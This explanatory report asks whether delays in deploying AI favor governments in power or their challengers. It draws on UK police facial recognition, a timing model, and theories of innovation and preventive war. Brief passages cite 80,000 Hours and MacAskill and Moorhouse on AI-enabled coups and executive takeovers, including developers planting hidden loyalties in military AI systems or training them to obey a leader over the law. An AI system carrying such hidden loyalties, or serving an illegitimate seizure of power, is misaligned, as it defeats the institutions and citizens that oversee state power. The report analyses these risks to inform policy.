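# Whether AI deployment lags favor governments in power or their challengers

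## What stands between an AI capability and political control?

Deployment lag is the time between an AI system being able to do a task and an organization using it for that task at a scale that matters. A model may be able to recognize faces or translate intercepted calls long before any police force gets useful work out of it, because the force also needs databases, trained staff, budgets and legal authority, which economists call complementary assets. The lag matters politically when the task affects who rules a country. The capability then has to be turned into political control, the ability to make people comply or stop them from resisting. This step is called conversion.

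Much of the interest in this subject comes from people who worry that AI could concentrate power. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that seizing a government has so far required the cooperation of many people, but that a small group with a big enough AI workforce might manage without them. But 80,000 Hours also concedes that "just having really good AI doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions". A group with that AI would still have to gain control of those institutions, and it is not obvious who benefits if that takes a long time.

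### From a laboratory result to an arrest

Police in England and Wales are a good case to follow because they have searched a national database by face since 2013 and official documents cover most of the steps. The software turns a face into a numerical template, compares it with stored templates and gives each pair a similarity score. It discards pairs that score below a set threshold, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. In retrospective matching, an officer submits a picture after a crime, for example from a doorbell camera. Live matching compares people walking past a police camera with a watchlist. Operator-initiated matching lets an officer photograph someone in the street and check the face on a phone.

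The National Physical Laboratory's test results for a facial recognition algorithm from the company Idemia came out in December 2025. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, the laboratory found settings at which the algorithm searches accurately with no significant difference between demographic groups. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had reason to want a new algorithm because the one then in use, from the company Cognitec, was more likely in some circumstances to return the wrong people from certain groups. The ministry's companion *Summary* (2025) on the Cognitec algorithm gives a success rate of over 99% in searches where the right person's picture was on file.

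The *access delay* is the time it takes to get hold of a model. The Home Office, for example, ran an open competition and compared the bidders' algorithms in its own test environment. The access delay is close to zero for many AI systems. At least 700 million people use leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The delay may be very long for other systems, since 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies already use some models they have not released to the public.

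Next the model has to be connected to real records and to the systems that people already work with. The time this takes is the *integration delay*. The Police National Database pools records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from other agencies, and its users can search about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people detained at police stations. The Idemia algorithm is to run in a new national matching service. The government has committed more than £26 million to a national system, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*. In December 2025 the Home Office expected an operational test early in 2026. On November 4, 2026, it announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that forces could roll out its newly tested algorithm "from next year". The first rollout would therefore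 come more than a year after the published result, in an organization that had run face searches for over a decade.

The ministry spent part of that year choosing settings, which are hard to get right, as well as integrating the system. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the laboratory's findings on the old algorithm led to a higher match threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches. Police chiefs told forces of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from officers.

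*Authority delay* is the wait for legal permission. Britain has no statute specific to police facial recognition; POST describes a mixture of common law, general legislation, codes of practice and police policies. The government consulted on a dedicated law from December 4, 2025 to February 12, 2026. The Home Office's reply, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), came on November 4 and states only an intention to legislate. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the official commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, was still asking what the bill would contain.

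None of this delayed the police. They run around 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the Home Office. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants the police to halt new deployments until Parliament has passed a law, says 100 officers in London are now testing handheld face matching. An authority delay holds back only an organization that needs new permission, or believes it does. Where the police can stretch existing powers to cover a new tool, they can keep using it before new limits are in place.

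A search of the database returns a list of possible matches. A trained operator compares them by eye, and an investigating officer must then look for corroboration, because a match counts as intelligence and not as evidence of identity. *Staff delay* is the time it takes to find and train these people, which can be years. Thirteen years after face search began, the police inspectorate found that some less experienced investigators did not know they had to corroborate a match (HMICFRS, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). In a Home Office survey released at the same time, nearly two-thirds of respondents could recall no training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 779 people answered, 13% of those eligible, so the true share could be quite different. Auditors, who check on the people running searches, are also in short supply. Seven forces had not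 appointed one, and two existing auditors could not access the database, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

*Physical equipment delay* is the time needed to buy, build and install hardware. It barely affects retrospective matching, because shops, drivers and householders have already installed the cameras, but it does slow live matching. POST reports that 13 of the 43 forces were using live matching by March 2026. Suffolk's force planned three days of live matching for early November 2026 with a van and cameras borrowed from Bedfordshire, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans.

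After a facial recognition system raises an alert, an officer still has to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. POST attributes 962 arrests to them, so fewer than half of the correct matches ended in an arrest. One reason is that police sometimes only want to check on a person. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Results also vary between forces, and a force can have the technology and still be some way from using it at a scale that matters. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces over a year and recorded 26 arrests. Suffolk's scanned 82,590 in August 2026 and recorded four, two of them during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts.

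The five delays overlap, so the total wait is shorter than their sum. A police force can train operators while it waits for a van, but it can't deploy the system until the last requirement is met. Outsiders often struggle to tell which requirement that will be. West Yorkshire Police expected in its own documents to have operator-initiated matching in 2026, but told Liberty Investigates, for *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, that it had set no date.

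What an organization finds indispensable also depends on how much error it will tolerate. In January 2026 Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in another city, and he spent nearly ten hours in detention. Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, had made its own visual assessment before the arrest. Choudhury is claiming damages from both forces. A government that does not mind arresting the wrong people, and that no court can hold liable, could do without most of the training and much of the law, which would shorten its lag.

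An arrest for burglary is not political control either, but the same chain would work on a strike organizer with a different watchlist. In Britain, the watchlist currently covers people wanted by the police or the courts. Political control begins when a government can arrest enough of its opponents this way that the rest stop opposing it.

### Incumbents, challengers and counterbalancing institutions

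An *incumbent* is whoever currently controls the state's means of coercion, mainly the executive and its police, intelligence and military agencies. One example is the British government of the day, whose Home Office buys the algorithms and pays for the vans.

A *challenger* is anyone outside that command who seeks power over the state. Challengers include armed groups fighting the government, opposition movements, coup plotters, and the head of an AI company who seeks control of the state. Someone on the government's payroll can also be outside its command, so a colonel who plots against the government is a challenger. The term implies no blame, since it also covers a peaceful movement against a dictator.

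A *counterbalancing institution* can limit those in power without itself seeking to rule. Examples include legislatures, auditors, courts and a free press. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother, and officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court. The court dismissed the case on April 21, 2026, finding that the revised policy put sufficient legal constraints on the technology's use. The police still had to defend their policy before a court that could have ruled against them.

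### Who is the defender?

It is tempting to ask whether delay helps the attacker or the defender. In politics those words do not stay put.

Suppose a few officers plan a coup, perhaps an AI-enabled one, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI systems in place of human supporters. The government is then the defender, and most people would want it to have capable police with good databases. Now suppose an elected president cancels the next election and ignores the judges who object. This is an executive takeover, in which leaders who already hold office seize unchecked power. The government is now the threat, and the defenders are the courts, the legislature and the public. The president could use the same police and databases against them.

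80,000 Hours describes ways that either a head of state or a government's challengers could use military AI to seize power. Developers might train the systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. Alternatively, company leaders, foreign adversaries or parts of the military might plant hidden loyalties in the systems and turn them on the government. 80,000 Hours also notes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so.

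Even in calm conditions, one ministry can both supply an AI capability and set up the checks on it. The Home Office procured the face-matching algorithm and is paying for the vans. Its minister also commissioned the inspection of how police use retrospective matching, and the ministry is now planning the watchdog that could take police forces to court. Whether the ministry is the defender or the threat depends on what its ministers intend, and future ministers may intend something else. So the claim that a delay "buys time" is incomplete unless it specifies who gets the time and against whom.

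### Two rival answers

One answer is delay, which gives defenders time to respond. New capabilities tend to appear in laboratories and product launches well before anyone can use them to rule a country. In the meantime, courts can hear cases, legislatures can pass laws, security services can find plotters, and the public can learn what is going on. A long lag would ease 80,000 Hours' concern that AI may advance too fast for societies to adapt. It would also ease what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This answer is consistent with the view that AI spreads slowly through organizations, whatever the models can do.

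The rival answer is that delay protects whoever is already in power. A challenger has to find databases, trained people, equipment and some claim to authority, whereas an incumbent has most of these before the model arrives and so can use it sooner. If the incumbent is the threat, its agencies may act under their existing powers while courts and legislatures are still holding hearings and consultations. The incumbent could then become entrenched, meaning able to block or ignore measures meant to restrain it, before those measures exist. 80,000 Hours also warns that power-seeking people in positions of authority might remove existing measures once they become inconvenient.

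## If everyone is slowed down, who gains time?

Suppose the police, the army, the courts, the opposition and every other organization in a country take an extra year to put a new AI system to work. The extra year gives none of them an advantage. A delay helps one side only if it holds the other side back for longer, or if only that side can use the time to prepare. A simple timing model, created for this report with invented numbers, helps to tell these cases apart.

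### A race between use and response

The clock starts on the day an AI system can first do a task that matters for political control, such as picking out strike organizers in a crowd. The model has three quantities, all in months:

- A is the actor's deployment lag.
- R is the time until an effective countermeasure is in force.
- E is the further time the actor needs, once it can use the capability, to become entrenched.

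The actor becomes entrenched A + E months after the start, so the countermeasure is in time if R < A + E.

The arithmetic is the same whether the actor is in government or challenging it. The actor might be an interior minister who wants to arrest the opposition, and the countermeasure a court order that the police obey. Or the actor might be a group of coup plotters, and the countermeasure a security service that finds them.

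| Case | A | R | E | A + E | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 30 | 24 | 36 | in time by 6 months |
| Add 12 months to both A and R | 24 | 42 | 24 | 48 | in time by 6 months |
| Double A and R but not E | 24 | 60 | 24 | 48 | 12 months late |
| Double A, R and E | 24 | 60 | 48 | 72 | in time by 12 months |
| Add 12 months to A alone | 24 | 30 | 24 | 48 | in time by 18 months |

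In the starting case, the countermeasure arrives 18 months after the actor begins to use the capability, and the actor needs 24 months to entrench itself. Adding a year to both A and R doesn't change the 18-month gap, so the delay doesn't affect the outcome.

A slowdown can also be proportional. If every public project needs twice as many approvals, for instance, the gap could double to 36 months. If entrenchment still takes 24 months, the countermeasure comes too late. Even a slowdown of one third would use up the margin. E could easily stay the same while A and R grow, because it may depend on things that have little to do with adopting AI, such as the date of the next election or the time it takes to replace senior judges.

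If E doubles too, events happen in the same order, only more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the course of history would not change if every historical process accelerated equally. They expect trouble because human deliberation and official schedules do not accelerate along with technology. For example, the US drug regulator has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

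People who say that delay buys time usually mean the case in the last row of the table. The actor is delayed by another year, perhaps because it can't find trained staff, while work on the countermeasure stays on schedule. The margin rises from 6 months to 18.

### If the response waits for visible use

All of these cases assume that someone starts work on the countermeasure on the first day, which is often untrue. If courts and legislators begin only when they see the capability in use, and then need r months, then R = A + r. The condition becomes A + r < A + E, which simplifies to r < E. The deployment lag, A, cancels out, so a longer lag doesn't help institutions that react only to visible use. For example, if the work takes 30 months and entrenchment takes 24, the countermeasure will be 6 months late whether the lag was one year or ten.

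British police began running face searches in 2013, and ministers announced their plan for a law on them 13 years later. It is hard to see what starting the searches later would have changed.

An earlier warning makes part of the delay usable for preparation. If the response starts w months after the clock does, only the A − w months between the warning and first use count. In the starting case, a warning after three months halves the margin, from 6 months to 3. Secrecy shortens the time available to respond. If the actor hides its use of the capability for v months, the countermeasure is in time only if v + r < E. This favors an incumbent that can classify its own programs.

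*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes where such warnings might come from. Reports on the computing power that developers use can indicate where new capabilities are likely to appear. Before a model is released, developers and outsiders can test it for dangerous capabilities. Later, there may be information about which organizations are integrating it, and then reports of incidents. A legislature that waits for incident reports acts only after all of A has passed.

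### Why institutions wait

One defensible reason for waiting is that nobody yet knows what to prepare for. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In the timing model, ignorance makes w large, and the growing difficulty of control makes r large.

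Collingridge also writes about entrenchment, but of technologies, which become entrenched when so much else has grown up around them that people can no longer change them cheaply. He found this problem worst in technologies with long lead times, high capital costs and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power, and he recommended keeping options open and deciding in small steps. A parliament that took his advice and did not fully trust its police would buy a one-year software licence before it bought a national system.

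The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares it with some forty years of environmental, health and safety regulation. Regulators started cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they largely caught up. As the harm grew, the case for control became easier to win, and engineers found cheaper ways to achieve it. The article adds that late controls succeed only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

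Politics does not reliably meet that condition. A car manufacturer may fight an emissions rule for years and lose, with the regulator still in place, but an executive that wins for long enough can pack the court or cancel the election. The encouraging record of pollution control therefore applies to politics only in the period before A + E.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* also offers a way to start controlling risks sooner, because a new technology often brings a familiar risk. Chemists understood what combustion puts into the air, whatever the engine was. Political abuse is similar. Legislators know what governments have done with lists of their opponents, so they can require warrants and audits without knowing which algorithm the police will buy. But the article's hard cases include risks that depend on political reactions and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly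 defined. AI in the hands of an ambitious executive has both features.

Controlling a risk also takes legal authority and political support, as well as knowledge of it. Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge on roughly this point. He wants the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions, but he does not explain how they would prevail over more powerful interests.

### Using the delay on purpose

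If a delay helps only those who start early, it makes sense to start early, and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Once a developer reaches a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period when people already know what the most advanced models can do but most bad actors can't yet do the same. Governments and companies could use this time to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-assisted hacking, for example, or to stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.

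Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Limited restrictions can delay a capability from becoming widely available, which adds months to A without changing R. Better forecasting can make the danger clear sooner, which reduces w. She does not promise that this will be enough, and she is not optimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together.

Toner's argument is about hackers and terrorists, who get hold of a capability late, and it explicitly excludes the most advanced developers. A head of government with access to unreleased models already has the capability when the buffer begins, and so does the head of the company that built them. The buffer mostly gives established institutions time to prepare for latecomers. Some latecomers will be terrorists, but in a dictatorship others could be the democratic opposition.

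Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation more broadly, as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability, holding fixed how far it has spread. Society can *avoid* a harmful use by making it difficult or costly, *defend* against it so that the attempt fails, or *remedy* the damage afterwards. In their example of election manipulation, governments criminalize interference, platforms use detection tools to label or remove fake media, and, in extreme cases, officials rerun the election. They cite reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia.

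Each kind of measure has its own deadline in the timing model. A measure meant to prevent any misuse has to be ready by A, which is month 12 in the starting case. One that is ready in month 30 is too late for that but may still weaken later attempts or undo earlier ones. Remedies have the latest deadline, A + E, but they also depend most on the cooperation of the people in power, since a government that won by cheating has to let the rerun go ahead.

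Early knowledge does not guarantee early action either. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. One of their recommendations is *staged release*, in which a company makes a new system available gradually so that society has longer to prepare. This raises A for people who get access last, but it does not slow the company itself or a security agency that is one of its first customers.

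### The temptation to strike first

The analysis so far has assumed that everyone keeps to a timetable. But people who can see a delay can often see who will be stronger when it ends, and the side that expects to be weaker by then has a reason to act now.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a rising state can't believably promise to be moderate later in return for peace now, because once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its chances are good, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing military power.

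Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same logic covers coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. Let Δ be the increase in one side's probability of winning, and d the share of the prize that a fight would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight at once when

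Δ(1 − d) > d.

If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold for Δ is 25 percentage points. A sudden shift of 30 points is enough to start a fight, but three successive shifts of 10 points are not, because each is below the threshold.

If a government announces that a national camera network will start identifying everyone at demonstrations in a year, opposition leaders have a reason to bring people onto the streets before then, and officers planning a coup have a reason to act sooner. Likewise, a president who expects a new auditor to uncover abuses next year may prefer to arrest critics this year. In each case the crisis comes during A, when nobody is using the new system yet and there seemed to be time to prepare.

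This complicates the advice to give early warning, because plotters learn how long they have from the same public announcement that prompts legislators to act. A longer delay may not help, since the side that expects to lose can wait and strike shortly before the switch-on. Powell's condition suggests that whether the change is gradual or sudden matters more than the length of the delay. A network that opens one city at a time shifts power in smaller steps than one that goes live nationwide overnight, even if both are complete on the same day.

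A further difficulty with coups is that surprise is so valuable. Powell shows that a large advantage from striking first can lead to fighting by the same mechanism, because a side that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Plotters who wait may be arrested before they are ready to act.

This does not predict that every delay ends in violence. Fearon doubts that preventive motives alone caused the First World War. He thinks that, together with other causes, they made Berlin more willing to risk it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses his theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, but its argument is about rival states with no authority above them.

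Such an authority may exist within a country. A court that the police obey can hold a government to its promise not to use the cameras against demonstrators, which gives the opposition less reason to act early. The temptation to strike first should therefore be greatest where courts are weak. A government could also limit its own power, for example by giving an independent body control of the database. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain from limiting its new strength if this spares it an attack. A government would probably accept such limits only if it feared a coup more than it wanted the cameras.

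### What the model leaves out

The model treats A, R and E as known numbers, but in practice they are guesses. Suppose R is equally likely to be 20 or 40 months. The countermeasure then has a 50% chance of being 4 months late, even though the average R is still 30 months, which would leave 6 months to spare.

The three quantities also affect one another. An agency that expects a restrictive law may hurry its purchase, which shortens A. A partial measure, such as a duty to publish every search, could slow an executive takeover even if it doesn't stop it, which would lengthen E. Entrenchment is usually a matter of degree, and entrenched governments sometimes fall.

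The race repeats with each new AI system, and a government that uses one system to weaken the courts will face a slower response when it uses the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme case in which people use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. They would then control the more powerful systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance.

The model's most serious omission is that it follows only one actor, although each contender for power has its own lag, A. Suppose a government can use a capability after 12 months and an armed group only after 36, so the government has it alone for 24 months. Delaying both by another year leaves that head start unchanged, but doubling both lags extends it to 48 months.

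## Does existing state machinery make AI easier to put to use?

The last example assumed that the government could use its new capability two years before the armed group could. The usual argument for this head start is that a government already owns much of what makes AI useful, while a challenger has to build it. The opposite argument is that old organizations find it hard to change, and that a ministry can own a database for decades without learning to do anything new with it. The first argument holds up well for finding a known person but much less well for predicting who will rebel.

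### Who profits from an invention

The economist David Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, asked why companies often earn little from their inventions while their customers and imitators do well. He argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets. One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to market in the early 1970s. Hospitals wanted training and service as well as a machine, and General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment, overtook EMI within a decade.

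An asset gives its owner this kind of power only if it is hard to get. An inventor who needs an ordinary factory can rent one and keep most of the profit. But if the invention needs something scarce that takes years to build, the owner of that asset can wait for the invention and then demand a large share of the profit.

British police face-matching fits this pattern. The Home Office could make software suppliers compete for its business, but they all had to work with the same national police database, which grows as police make arrests. An opposition party might be able to license the same software, but it would have no custody images to search and no officers to send when it found a match.

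The power to arrest is the hardest state asset for a challenger to copy, because anyone who could arrest people at will would already be close to governing. Informants take years to recruit, and they tell the police whom to look for. Tax revenue pays for staff and repairs long after an AI system launches, when a private backer might have lost interest. Databases are probably the easiest asset to copy. A challenger can collect photographs from social media or steal official records, and a large technology company may hold more data on many citizens than the police do.

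Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, adds that AI particularly suits autocrats because it makes surveillance cheaper and works well against challengers outside the regime. It also eases a principal-agent problem, which is that rulers depend on police and soldiers who may disobey orders.

Teece's reasoning assumes that the invention is easy to imitate. If a single company has the best model and can refuse to supply it, that company may get the better terms instead. His theory is also about who ends up with the gains, not how soon they arrive. A police force with excellent records, for example, may still take years to change how it works.

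### Money and reorganization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes *adoption-capacity theory* to explain why some armies adopt new ways of fighting before others. An adopter needs money to buy or build the technology, and the organizational capacity to change how it recruits, trains or operates. An innovation that costs a lot but requires little reorganization favors rich incumbents, while one that is cheap but requires deep reorganization favors newer, nimbler organizations, which have fewer habits to unlearn.

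The table places three uses of AI separately on these two scales because AI as a whole does not have a single place on them. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many different things possible, rather than to a particular weapon. The placements are rough judgments and do not come from Horowitz.

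| Use of AI | Money needed | Reorganization needed | Likely to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching an existing database | Low for the owner, very high for anyone who must build the database first | Little, since the same staff follow much the same procedure | The incumbent |
| Monitoring cameras across a city | High | Moderate, since someone has to act on alerts at once | A rich incumbent with officers to spare |
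| Largely automated units, in which a few people direct many machines | Low to very high, depending on the machines | Deep, since command, training and promotion all change | A newer organization that can afford the machines |

The last row is the one that should worry incumbents, and armed groups can already afford some machines, such as cheap drones. But a government can found a new agency, which would have few old habits and could start with the state's money and legal powers. Its main difficulties are likely to be rivals in the older agencies and a ruler who doubts its loyalty.

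Scholars also dispute what makes an organization flexible. When Horowitz applied his theory to terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, he measured a group's rigidity by its age. Critics writing on H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, argue that size is a better guide. The two measures can give opposite answers. A small intelligence service founded decades ago should adopt AI easily if size matters, but with difficulty if age does. The measures also conflict for the biggest AI companies, which are young but no longer small.

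Someone who can't adopt an innovation may still be able to counter it. Horowitz's dissertation, also called *The diffusion of military power*, lists countering as one possible response, along with forming alliances and moving toward neutrality. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) describes how protesters in Hong Kong countered police cameras with umbrellas, masks and laser pointers. A mask costs almost nothing and requires no reorganization, so the incumbent's lead in controlling crowds can be smaller than its lead in adopting cameras.

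### New parts and new arrangements

In adoption-capacity theory, some organizations can't reorganize in the way they need to in order to adopt a new technology. An organization may also fail to notice that it needs to reorganize.

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studies established companies that struggled with changes that looked minor. It distinguishes a product's components from its architecture, which is how the components work together. If someone invents a better blade, a company that makes large ceiling fans can fit it and carry on. A portable fan also has a blade, a motor and a control system, and these are much the same components, but they affect one another differently once the motor sits in the room next to the blade. The company may think it understands the new product because it recognizes all the parts.

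Henderson and Clark attribute the mistake to how organizations store knowledge. Over the years, a company settles which teams talk to each other, which information they can ignore and which solutions to try first. These habits save a lot of time while the architecture stays the same. When it changes, the motor and blade teams keep meeting as before, but they may be discussing the wrong things. A radical change is easier to recognize because everyone can see that the old knowledge is obsolete.

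Their evidence comes from the makers of equipment for printing circuits on silicon wafers. They collected costs and sales for every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. In 1973 Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask against the wafer and shine light through it. The next generation of aligners left a small gap between mask and wafer to keep them from damaging each other. The mechanism that sets the gap therefore became critical, and its accuracy depended on how it fitted with the rest of the machine.

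Kasper made slight changes to its old mechanism and put the new aligner on sale. When customers complained of poor accuracy, the company blamed errors in their processing, which had caused most of the trouble with the older machines. A Kasper team then examined a rival aligner from Canon and concluded it was a copy. Canon went on to take 67% of sales in that generation, against Kasper's 8%, and Kasper left the industry in 1981. Kasper had other problems too, including several changes of top management. But the industry went through four changes of architecture like this one, and a new entrant took the lead each time.

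A police force that replaces its matching algorithm with a better one has changed a component, and its officers and operators run searches as before. Scanning everyone in a city changes how they work together, even if the cameras and the algorithm are the same. The alert now comes before anyone has reported a crime, and it is useful only if an officer is close enough to respond. Managers who treat citywide scanning as an extension of the old searches may blame false alarms on careless operators, much as Kasper blamed its customers.

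Henderson and Clark suggest that their idea may apply to other organized work, but they tested it only on products. Governments seem prone to the recognition problem. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, warn that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or years out of date. Existing rules can also shape how an organization handles a new problem. Nagar and Eaves cite research on American social media platforms, which removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because a specific law backed only the copyright complaints.

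Kasper's customers could buy from Canon, but citizens can't switch to a better-run police force, which favors incumbent governments. A clumsy interior ministry survives, and it loses its lead through inertia only if a challenger can exploit the new arrangement first. Even a well-organized challenger can do little with a citywide camera network if it has no arrest powers. Incumbents lack this protection with automated fighting units, because there an armed challenger competes with the army directly.

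### Governments that bought the technology and gained little

Many governments buy cameras, software and a control room as a single package, which vendors call a "safe city." The number of cameras installed mostly measures what the government spent. A useful audit would count the cameras that still work and compare crime in the streets they cover with crime in similar streets elsewhere. Even working equipment can lead to very few arrests, as in Hampshire.

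After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the hijab rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the rules in public. In January 2026 protesters filled the streets in all 31 provinces, and the regime used live ammunition and foreign militias to put them down, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Existing state machinery did save the government, but mainly through armed force.

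Anastasopoulos and Lian think that surveillance disappoints rulers for a reason that better engineering won't remove. Software that scores people for risk needs a threshold. With a low threshold the police harass many innocent people, some of whom become opponents. With a high one they miss real threats. The trouble is worst when the people they want are rare, which a little arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the share of organizers in the group that the police scan, *s* the share of those organizers whom the software flags, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then the share of flagged people who really are organizers is

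s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of software that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in ten thousand is a genuine threat. If accuracy here means that the software flags 99% of organizers (*s*) and 1% of everyone else (*f*), then in a city of a million people with 100 organizers, it flags 99 organizers and 9,999 other people. More than 99% of the people flagged are therefore innocent.

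If the police have informants who supply a list of 1,000 names that includes all 100 organizers, the same software flags 99 organizers and nine other people, so about 92% of its alerts are correct. This illustrates Teece's argument. The AI is the same, but it is now useful because its owner also has a network of informants that took years to build. A challenger looking for the government's secret police among a million residents would have the same software, but a smaller share of its alerts would be correct.

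The example also explains why Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish identifying a person already on file from picking out "risky" people from the whole population. They accept that AI is good at the first. London's live face matching, which raised very few false alerts, is an example, since the system only had to recognize people on a watchlist, not guess anyone's intentions.

The further claim that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible is true, but software can be useful to a police state without being perfect. If *f* fell from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the software in the example would raise about 100 false alarms along with its 99 correct ones, and many secret police forces would gladly accept that. It is less clear that *f* can fall so far when people change their behavior to avoid detection and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

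A ruler may also not mind the false alarms. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), points to Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population on an unprecedented scale. PRIO judges that some kinds of technological control work exactly as intended and have made it much harder for dissidents to organize anonymously. False positives restrain a government when the people it wrongly targets can hurt it, which a closely policed minority usually can't do.

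China's covid health codes, shown on phones as green, yellow or red, could decide whether someone was allowed to travel or even leave home. In 2022, when a banking scandal in Henan province led depositors to plan a protest, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from traveling. The officials could put the codes to this new use almost at once because the system and the means of enforcing it were already in place, and they needed no prediction because they knew whom they wanted to stop.

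The resentment lasted longer, and in November 2022 protests against the covid controls broke out in several cities, where some crowds held up blank sheets of paper. On December 7 Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation. Anastasopoulos and Lian read the reversal as a failure of rigid automated control. That may overstate the software's role, since people had also spent nearly three years under lockdown rules and the economy was suffering. The authorities later detained or pressured some protesters, so they could still find individuals even though they had failed to prevent the protests.

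### Fear spoils the data

Repression can degrade the data that a government's AI systems learn from, a difficulty called the *authoritarian data problem*. When people expect punishment for criticizing the government, they keep quiet or use coded language. The censors' software then has few examples of the criticism it is supposed to catch.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested AI censorship with Chinese censorship data. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the experiment used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and a Chinese social media company's model that scores posts for political sensitivity. Yang found that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially in political crises. Censors need the software most during a crisis,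 when people also start to say things they did not say before.

Adding more posts from the censored platform hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users wrote without Chinese censorship, improved it significantly. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts 2023) therefore describes effects in both directions, with censorship and propaganda affecting AI built in democracies and data from democracies helping autocracies repress. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang 2024) notes that China has banned ChatGPT as a threat to its censorship, though the open internet is also a source of the subversive text that China's own censors lack.

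It is uncertain how much borrowed data can help. Law (2026) says in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that political talk on Western platforms often differs from the coded speech on Chinese ones, and that in simulations the added data did not make up for the bias. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist, so he has reasons to hope that censorship software works poorly. His account is compatible with Yang's result, since the software can improve a good deal and still fall short. Language models have also been trained on far more text since Farrell described the experiment, and they may now be better at unfamiliar puns and allusions.

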